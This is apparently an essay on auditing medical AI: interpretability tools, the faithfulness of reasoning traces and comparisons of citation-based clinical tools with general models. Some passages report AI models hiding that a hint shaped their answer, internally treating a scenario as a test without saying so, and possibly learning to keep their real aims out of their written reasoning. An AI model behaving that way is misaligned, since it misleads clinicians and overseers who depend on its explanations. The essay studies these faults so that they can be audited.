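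Reading all of a neural network's parameters wouldn't explain the model. In the pneumonia model, the −0.3 for asthma has a meaning that a doctor can dispute. In a neural network, a parameter of −0.3 might set the strength of the connection between two neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from earlier parts of the network by a parameter, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. The effect of the −0.3 therefore depends on what those neurons respond to, which depends on thousands of other parameters and on the text the model is processing. With an open-weight model, an auditor can repeat every multiplication and get the same answer as the hospital without finding out why the model rated the breathless woman as urgent.

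### Maps of where a network looks

Developers of image models often provide a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected a network's output. One simple method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a label.

Rudin shows why a convincing saliency map may reveal little about how a model chose a label. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whichever label the user asks about. In medicine, a map that highlights the base of the left lung might accompany a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the same area could light up for fluid or a collapsed lung. Rudin objects that developers usually show maps only for the correct label, which hides the problem.

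An auditor can repeat the flute test on a medical model by requesting maps for diagnoses that the patient doesn't have. The auditor can also cover the highlighted area and check whether the score falls further than it does after covering a random patch of the same size. A third test is to replace the network's trained parameters with random ones. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing much of what the network learned. A map that passes all these tests still gives only a location and doesn't explain how the network interpreted the tissue there.

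### Features, neurons and translations

Researchers who want more than a location look at activations, the numbers that neurons produce while a model is running. This was difficult early on because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

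Researchers separate the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, then reconstructs the original activations from those features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. In a medical model, one feature might be active whenever a note describes chest pain.

The reconstruction loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting reconstructed activations back into a language model at just one layer usually made it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Rudin's objection applies here too, since an auditor who reads the features is reading an imitation that performs much worse than the original.

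Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread the early evidence. He blames most of the confusion on faults in the old image model's design and on weak tools. He reports that ordinary design improvements make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer easy to interpret. He also argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would include an 8-billion-parameter medical model. In a friendly reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Most commercial medical products use such models. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't fully explain how millions of them produce one triage decision.

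A more modest approach is to look only at what medical training changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the base models, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. If that holds for medical facts, a wrong dose that a developer has trained away may still be in the model. Although their experiments used general models, an outside auditor could try the same comparison on Apertus-8B and its Meditron version, because the parameters of both are public, but not on OpenEvidence.

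Activations can also be translated into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information, but it doesn't directly require every sentence to be true. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

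The descriptions also included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. That could help with Keeling's worry about racially biased wording in psychiatric records, because an auditor could check whether a model's activations contain a guess about the patient's race when the note doesn't state it. Finding one wouldn't prove that the guess affected the advice, so the auditor would still have to change the note's wording and compare the model's answers.

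Two leading labs have scaled back their hopes of explaining a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

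So a hospital can expect better tools for investigating specific suspicions about a language model, provided that it or its auditor has the parameters, but not a complete explanation of any model soon, even a small one. Lindsey thinks such tools are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

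## Whether written reasoning shows how a model decided

Many doctors can read a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, but few will ever look at its activations. For the breathless woman, the trace might list her fast pulse, low oxygen and long flight, raise the possibility of a clot in the lung, and conclude that she needs urgent assessment. It would look much like a junior doctor's notes, and researchers often treat such text as a record of how the model worked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,000 recent papers that involve reasoning traces. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 had central claims that would fail if the traces didn't reflect the model's computation.

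A trace is medically correct if its facts and inferences are right, persuasive if readers believe it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The breathless woman's trace is medically correct and would probably persuade a nurse. But if the model rates almost every 68-year-old as urgent, whatever their pulse or oxygen reading, the trace is unfaithful, and the nurse has no warning that the next 68-year-old, who has a sprained wrist, will probably be rated urgent too. A trace that gave the woman's age as the only reason would be faithful but medically incorrect.

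Checking a trace against a list of facts it should contain can't establish faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about scoring schemes for clinical reasoning, because a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning didn't cause its answer. Finding out what caused the answer requires changing something and running the model again.

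Readers' opinions of a model's replies also don't show how it decided. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three closed models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5's replies as the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm, while the lay people rated all three models about equally. Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT-5's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete.

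### Editing the question or the trace

An auditor can test faithfulness by editing the question. For example, the auditor could delete the long flight from the woman's note and run the model again. If the answer changes from "urgent" to "can wait", the flight affected the decision, and the original trace should have mentioned it.

The auditor can also leave the note alone and edit the trace, replacing "low oxygen" with "normal oxygen" and letting the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the trace, edits like this should often change it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached that answer whatever the trace contained, or it may have used the real oxygen reading, which is still in the note.

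Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The other 90% of steps are not necessarily false, because an exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could often reach it with one clue missing.

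Although they report that removing passages improved answers more often than it harmed them, their figures imply that it spoiled more answers than it repaired. They compare two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, and its average accuracy fell by about two points when passages were missing. This implies that removals spoiled about 5% of the 92 right answers and repaired about a third of the 8 wrong ones.

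Their test with hints is more worrying. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. Following a hint from the person asking the question isn't absurd, but in a hospital the hint could be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. The trace could then present the referring doctor's guess as a conclusion drawn from the patient's symptoms.

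### An audit of 14 models

Xu, Gao and colleagues used both tests on a much larger scale in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). They devised 30 kinds of edit, 17 for traces and 13 for questions, and applied them to four sets of medical questions, collecting about 364,000 outputs from 14 models. Eleven of the models were open-weight (five general, four medical and two with extra training in step-by-step reasoning), and three were closed.

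Some of the question edits changed the patient's age or sex. Others turned a finding into its opposite, so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". For these edits, the researchers calculated a chain-decoupling rate:

Chain-decoupling rate = edited questions where the trace omits the new information and the answer stays the same / all edited questions

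One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's new trace still described the condition as acute mountain sickness, and the model again chose acetazolamide, so this case counts towards the decoupling rate.

The rate averaged 72.9% across the 11 open-weight models, each tested on 965 edited questions. The table shows seven of these models. The last column gives the share of edited questions where the answer changed but the trace left out the new information.

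| Model | Type | Accuracy | Decoupling rate | Answer changed, edit not in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 51% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 54% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | General, reasoning | 60% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Med42-8B | Medical | 66% | 68.1% | 15.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Medical, reasoning | 55% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | Medical | 38% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
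| Meditron-7B | Medical | 24% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

Medical training made no consistent difference. The five general models without extra reasoning training averaged 79% and the four medical models averaged 70%, but Meditron-7B accounts for that gap, and the other three medical models averaged 84%. BioMistral's very high rate is partly due to its short traces, which leave little room to mention anything. They averaged about 21 words, compared with about 160 across the panel.

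Meditron-7B, a 2023 predecessor of the Meditron models in *Fully Open Meditron*, has by far the lowest decoupling rate because its answers kept changing, usually with no sign of the edit in the trace. Its accuracy is 24%, about what guessing would achieve, so the low rate doesn't count in its favour.

Xu and colleagues also edited the traces by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers and inserting irrelevant sentences. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. They then asked the nine models without extra reasoning training to answer without writing a trace. The median model scored 0.4 points higher that way, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points higher.

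### What the decoupling rate leaves out

An unchanged answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. For example, acetazolamide may well be the best of the four options for chronic mountain sickness too.

The only remaining evidence of a fault is therefore the information missing from the trace, but a trace doesn't have to mention every fact. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful trace should reflect a clinically meaningful change even if the answer stays the same. But if a model didn't use a patient's age, a trace that omits the age accurately describes what the model did. The mountain sickness trace has a worse fault because it contradicts the question, yet the decoupling rate counts omissions and contradictions the same way.

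The cases in which the answer changed are a fairer test, because the edit affected the model and a complete trace would mention it. On average, answers changed for 19.5% of the edited questions, and in about 85% of those cases the trace didn't mention the new information. The figure was 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, 83% for Med42-8B and 96% for HuatuoGPT-o1, so medical training still doesn't seem to make traces more complete.

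The two clinicians assessed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a model reclassified a case of apparent sepsis as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

The software that searched the traces for new information made mistakes, but they don't seem to explain the result. It looked for particular words, and in a spot check, one of the researchers found that about half of the mentions it counted weren't real responses to the edit. When a language model judged the traces by meaning instead, the average decoupling rate was 74.3%, almost the same as before.

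The trace edits are weaker evidence. As the researchers acknowledge, the models could still see the original question and solve it again. Many of the edits were also too mild to change a diagnosis. One inserted a sentence such as "Observe that the question uses standard notation." Another shifted a random number in the trace by up to seven, and the published rule would allow that to be a step number. Even if a trace contributed to an answer, edits like these could leave the answer unchanged. The researchers call the traces "decorative", meaning that the text doesn't drive the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling the traces unfaithful.

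Most of the open-weight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. A hospital could run models like these itself, so the results are relevant to the case for small medical models, but they are much less informative about the leading models of late 2026. The researchers couldn't calculate a decoupling rate for the three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because they had saved only those models' answers to the edited questions.

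### Edits that contradict the answer

Answers change much more often when an edit changes a central part of the reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about X-rays and scans. They used another language model to change one clinical fact in each reasoning trace, such as whether a mass was present, and kept the cases where the edited trace implied a different answer. They then had the medical model continue from the edited trace as if it had written it.

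LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by an altered reasoning trace in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. When the researchers reworded a trace without changing any facts, LLaVA-Med changed its answer in only 3.3% of cases and MedGemma in 0.5%, so the models were responding to the medical content.

The result depended on how the researchers inserted the edit. When they put the same text in the prompt under the label "Evidence", LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. An auditor who ran only this version would conclude that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly don't depend on its reasoning. The other version requires control over the text that the model continues from, which is easy with an open-weight model and often impossible with a closed product.

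These traces were also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and most of the questions needed only a yes or no. A trace that describes an enlarged heart practically answers the question of whether the heart is enlarged. Edits to whether something was present had the most effect, changing 86.0% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 74.3% of MedGemma's. Swapping left and right changed only 17.2% and 47.4%, though each of those two figures is based on fewer than 40 cases. A doctor therefore shouldn't assume that a trace and its answer refer to the same side of the body.

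Together, the two studies suggest that a model's answer follows its reasoning trace when a step in the trace nearly settles the question, but may not when the model can get the answer directly from the question. Difficulty probably matters too. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that models need their written steps to solve hard problems, in which case the steps do help produce the answer. A model doesn't need those steps for an exam question it can answer from memory.

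### Similar patients and unfinished reasoning

If traces recorded a stable method of diagnosis, a model should reason in similar ways about similar patients. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for this consistency in 750 traces that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about 50 difficult published cases. Software turned each trace into a diagram linking findings to possible diagnoses, and Patel compared the diagrams on a scale from 0 to 1.

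Diagrams for similar cases scored 0.475 for similarity on average, and those for dissimilar cases scored 0.472. Two diagrams that the software made from the same trace scored 0.825, so the method could detect similarity. Scores were also nearly the same whether two models both diagnosed a case correctly (0.488) or both got it wrong (0.484). A hospital therefore shouldn't take similar-looking reasoning from two models as a sign that their shared diagnosis is correct.

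Patel sensibly warns that an audit of one representative case may not apply to similar ones, but the measure is too rough to prove much. Most of each score came from the general form of the diagrams rather than their medical content. On content alone, even two diagrams of the same trace scored only 0.43. The groups of similar cases were also broad, so two puzzling neurological cases may have few findings in common. No doctors did the same task, so nobody knows how consistent expert reasoning would be on this scale. An auditor of a triage tool would learn more from nearly identical patients, for example by writing the breathless woman's note in ten ways and comparing the results.

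A model can also state a diagnosis in its trace long before it gives an answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) adapted a 31-billion-parameter Google model for maternal and child health and tested it on 434 cases. In 94 of them, the model failed to give a usable answer on its first attempt, usually because it reached a 3,000-token limit while still reasoning. But it had already stated a diagnosis in 75 of those 94 traces. When the researchers made the model finish, its answer matched that diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases. In 35 of them, the model had selected the same diagnosis more than once in the last part of the trace.

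The earlier reasoning in a trace may still be useful even if the final stretch adds very little. The 434 cases came in pairs, with details that pointed to different diagnoses. The model got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly, and in 63.6% when it reasoned first and the researchers made it finish where necessary. By contrast, the smaller, older models that Xu and colleagues tested mostly gained nothing from writing a trace. The improvement might not come from the medical content, however. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve some problems, apparently by giving them more computation before the answer.

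The final answer sometimes differed from the conclusion in the reasoning trace. In one case, the trace ended with a diagnosis of juvenile arthritis, but the final answer was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which was correct. In another, the diagnosis in the trace was "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy", meaning heavy bleeding after birth because the blood wasn't clotting, but the final answer mentioned only the bleeding. A doctor who read only the answer would have missed the clotting problem, which affects treatment.

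### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues call a reasoning trace faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every critical cause of that answer. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a model may have reasoned badly, and a faithful trace would show that.

They describe several ways a trace can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer. A model may be given an answer in the prompt and write a justification without mentioning that the prompt supplied it, which they consider actively misleading. A model may also make a mistake and silently correct it, for example by calculating that one side of a triangle is 16 cm and then using the correct figure, 13, in the next step. Or it may take a shortcut that the text leaves out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, part of its computation estimated the rough size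 of the total, but its explanation described only the school method of carrying the one. They accept that traces with silent corrections or missing shortcuts can still be useful. They think part of the problem is that a model computes along many paths at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that a reasoning trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short explanation of a huge computation has to omit most of it. They tested this mainly on small general models, using general-knowledge questions with misleading hints, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. At least 80% of the traces failed a test that counts a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer.

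They then generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more traces barely raised that chance. I find this part of the reply unconvincing for medicine, because a doctor normally reads one trace. If each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%.

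Their stronger evidence separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace:

Direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

Effect through the trace = p(original question, trace written after the hint) − p(original question, original trace)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Suppose a referral letter suggests that the breathless woman is having a panic attack. With her original note and trace, the model gives that diagnosis a probability of 10%. Adding the letter but keeping the old trace raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. If we instead leave out the letter but use the trace the model wrote after seeing it, the probability is 35%, so the effect through the trace is 25 points. That trace might never mention the letter, but it could cover the woman's anxiety at length and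 her oxygen reading only briefly.

Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind with the professor hint for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. This is good evidence that a trace can help produce an answer without revealing what shaped the trace. A doctor reading such a trace would still not know that the diagnosis came from the letter.

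The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues agree that a reasoning trace needn't list every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. Both groups want researchers to use other tests alongside the trace. They differ mainly over how serious an omission is. In medicine, a referral letter that changes the diagnosis is surely a critical cause, and a trace that omits it is inadequate for the reader, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

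Barez and colleagues argue for asking more of a model's explanations than of a doctor's, even though doctors can rationalize too, because people can cross-examine a human expert and check the account against documents. They add that training can teach a model, even by accident, to keep its real aims out of the text.

### What a doctor can still do with a trace

A reasoning trace can expose a misread fact even if it doesn't faithfully show how the model decided. If a patient's note describes chronic symptoms and the trace calls them acute, a doctor can see the mistake in seconds. The doctor can then point it out and run the model again, though the answer may not change. A trace with no such mistakes is weaker evidence about whether the model read the note correctly, since it may have misread something the trace doesn't mention.

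A doctor can also judge the argument on its merits. Barez and colleagues mention a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar training cases but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes the process, yet it can help a doctor check the diagnosis. If a trace gives the breathless woman's pulse, oxygen and flight as reasons for a scan, the doctor can decide whether they justify one without knowing what happened inside the model. But Barez and colleagues warn that a good argument may hide a bad method that will fail on another patient.

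An auditor can use a reasoning trace as a list of things to test. The auditor can change each fact the trace cites and check whether the answer changes, then do the same with facts it omits, such as the patient's sex or the referring doctor's opinion. If changing an omitted fact changes the answer, that is the more important finding, because no reader of the trace would have suspected it.

Traces can also help developers sort out errors. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy scores do little to explain why a particular answer was wrong, and that evaluators should also assess whether the written steps are valid and faithful. A hospital with fifty missed emergencies could group them by the first visible mistake in the trace: a misread vital sign, a diagnosis never mentioned, or a correct diagnosis with the wrong level of urgency. Each group suggests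 a possible fix, which the hospital can test by rerunning the cases.

Software could also compare each trace with its final answer. If the trace mentions a clotting problem that the answer omits, a clinician should see both the trace and the answer before treating the patient.

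## Question-answering tools with curated libraries compared with general models

A doctor can open a cited document, which people wrote, whereas a reasoning trace comes from the same model as the answer and so offers no independent check. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes how companies market OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and similar tools as a solution to general models making things up. In June 2026, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that three general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Within about a month, two other comparisons had found that clinical tools performed better.

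### From question to cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation starts with a library of documents. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues name the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews among OpenEvidence's partners in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. In a typical system, software splits each document into passages of a few hundred words. A separate model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.

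When a doctor asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too and compares it with each stored passage:

Similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths keeps the similarity between −1 and 1. For example, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the same question.

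The software takes the best matches, often after combining this search with a keyword search. It numbers them, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them by number. The model generates these citations the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the basic procedure doesn't ensure that a sentence citing passage 7 agrees with that passage, although a developer can add a check afterwards.

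### Where retrieval breaks

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor orders a D-dimer test, which measures fragments of broken-down clot in the blood. Her result is 600 micrograms per litre. The traditional cut-off for ordering a scan is 500. A newer rule for people over 50 sets the cut-off at ten times the patient's age, which makes hers 680, but it applies only if the doctor doesn't already think a clot is likely.

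The search may fetch the wrong document. An old review that uses the 500 cut-off can match the question as well as a current guideline, because the search compares subject matter but not date, authority or type of patient. The model would then recommend a scan based on a genuine but outdated paper. Eric Oermann, senior author on the *Nature Medicine* study, told Palmer that these systems can grab the wrong references.

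The model may also misread the right document. It might find the newer rule and advise against a scan because 600 is below 680, without mentioning that the rule doesn't apply when the doctor thinks a clot is likely. The woman's doctor may well think so, given her fast pulse, low oxygen and long flight.

A model may give correct advice but cite a source that doesn't support it. For example, it could have learned a newer cut-off in training but cited an older review because that was the closest passage in the prompt. A doctor who opens the review will find a different cut-off and won't know which to believe.

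An auditor can separate these faults more easily than faults inside a model. If the auditor puts the right guideline into the prompt and the advice becomes correct, the fault was in the search. If the advice is still wrong, the model misread the guideline. This test requires control over the model's input. With a closed product, the auditor can see only the question, the answer and the references.

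### Whether a source supports its sentence

To measure citation support, a checker splits an answer into separate claims, opens the source cited for each one, and judges whether it supports the claim. The pass rate needs to be high because one answer can contain many claims. If 95% of claims are supported and failures are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Lotan and colleagues' check of OpenEvidence's references did not include this claim-by-claim assessment.

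The newest measurement, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), uses 1,536 items written by physicians. Every medical claim in its scoring criteria links to a specific passage in a specific version of a source. Ten language models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on questions about what guidelines contain, but 0.292 to 0.658 on standardized cases and 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory cases.

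On real cases, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about the patient, with a mean score of 0.770, but they scored 0.165 for matching evidence to those facts and 0.160 for recommendations. A model that can recite the D-dimer rule may therefore fail to apply it to a particular patient. The automated grader agreed closely with the majority of three physicians overall, but less closely on how models applied evidence, so the lowest scores are among the less certain ones. The materials were in Chinese, and the scores don't transfer directly to OpenEvidence or UpToDate.

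*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tests citations to a patient's own hospital notes. Its grader checks the cited notes against the model's own answer, even if that answer differs from the official one. This is a sensible way to measure support, but a model could earn credit for correctly citing the basis of a wrong answer. Of the 23 models tested, 20 scored lower when they had to name the relevant notes themselves than on the multiple-choice version.

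Vendors have started to add their own checks. Palmer describes OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. The grade helps a doctor distinguish a large trial from a case report, but an answer can still cite a large trial for a claim the trial doesn't support. Doximity, a competitor, has specialist physicians review a subset of its tool's answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias.

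### The *Nature Medicine* study

Oermann and his colleagues at NYU Langone submitted their study in December 2025. The first manuscript, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used older models and two public tests. One of the journal's reviewers said it had fundamental flaws and objected that no physician had judged the answers blind. The researchers then added a third stage with blinded clinicians. The journal's *Peer Review File* describes the revised study in detail.

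One study compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search switched on. In the first stage, the systems answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, and GPT and Claude also beat both clinical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

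The second stage used 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench. The three general models graded every answer, including their own, against physician-written criteria and settled disagreements by majority vote.

For the third stage, the researchers took 100 anonymized queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US clinicians rated the six systems' answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of the 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians, which produced 1,800 sets of ratings. The sixth system was Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. The last column of the table counts the problems that raters described in optional notes about low-scoring answers.

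| System | HealthBench | Clinicians' mean rating | Queries refused | Problems in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

The clinicians' ratings are the main evidence, and the researchers came to agree with a reviewer that HealthBench should be secondary. All the statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. The gap is modest. Claude led OpenEvidence by 0.28 points, which is equivalent to OpenEvidence scoring one point lower on about one rating in four. But all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and a free Google search feature did as well as either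 tool.

The researchers concluded from OpenEvidence's clarity score of 2.84 that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, which seems too generous. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below any general model's overall rating. In their notes, raters complained 13 times that its answers were disorganized, but also 15 times that they were incomplete and 12 times that they left out safety-critical information. The researchers sorted these notes into categories afterwards, so the counts illustrate the problems but don't measure them precisely.

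UpToDate's result depends heavily on how its refusals were scored. If the raters gave each refusal a 1 on every dimension, the answers it did give averaged about 3.68, which would put them level with the general models' answers. If the refusals were left out of the average, its answers were worse than the general models'. Refusing can be the right behaviour for a tool meant to stay within its library, but a doctor with a waiting patient still has to look elsewhere.

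The raters also marked answers that were harmful or contained hallucinations (invented statements). The systems didn't differ significantly on either measure, but 100 queries are too few to estimate the rates of rare events well. By the rule of three, even a system with no harmful answers in 100 could have a true rate of up to 3%. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't assess the quality of citations, the feature that most distinguishes the clinical tools from a model answering from memory.

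### Objections and replies

OpenEvidence's main complaint was that general models may have trained on the questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, told Palmer that the study compared a model that had the answers in its training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. The researchers accept that such contamination was possible in the first two stages. They reply that nobody outside NYU had seen the 100 clinical queries used in the third stage, and that the models fell into the same two groups on those queries. That is a good answer for the third stage, but the first two stages then provide little independent evidence.

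HealthBench could also favour OpenAI's style of answer, because OpenAI created it. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench but came second to it with the clinicians, which would fit such a bias. The first manuscript used a single OpenAI model as the grader. Replacing it with three models reduced the reliance on one company, but a reviewer wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies," and pointed out that the circularity remained.

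The researchers queried the general models through programming interfaces but typed the questions for the clinical tools into a web browser, because those tools had no public programming interface. The browser versions may have had hidden instructions or length limits. The reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the researchers declined because a doctor who uses the product also gets its formatting. This is reasonable for comparing products as doctors use them, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the underlying models. Later testing suggests that the method of access matters. In the NOHARM benchmark, clinical products scored lower when tested by hand than through a programming interface in every case where researchers had both results, although the two rounds of testing took place at different times.

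The clinicians also disagreed a lot about individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers note that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are 3s and 4s. They also report higher agreement on whether an answer was acceptable at all, from 0.55 to 0.83. That statistic is twice the share of matching judgments, minus 1, so 0.55 means that raters matched about 78% of the time.

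Low agreement between raters mostly adds noise, which can average out over 300 ratings per system and leave a stable ranking, as happened here. Averaging can't remove a preference that the raters share. Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that she wasn't surprised clinicians preferred the general models, because they are more fluent and conversational. Raters could still be influenced by that style when the systems' names were hidden.

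The queries may also favor GPT models, because NYU's clinicians had originally put them to a GPT system, and people learn what a tool is good at and bring it that kind of question. The researchers published their rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set, and UpToDate objected that others couldn't reproduce the work. Publishing all the queries would let outsiders check for this bias, but it would also let future models train on them.

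A reviewer had also objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories from two clinical tools and three general models. The researchers agreed and removed every grouped analysis, but the broader claim remains in their title, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It demanded a retraction and an apology. Oermann told Spichak that he and his colleagues stand by the results and had disclosed their interests as required. They submitted the manuscript on 1 December 2025, so the timing is suspicious only if the refusal came before that. A hospital building its own clinical model has something to gain when commercial ones look weak.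 But Oermann's group also published the Lang1 results, which favour specialist models, and the researchers cited that paper in their replies as the opposing view.

### A comparison on OpenEvidence's questions

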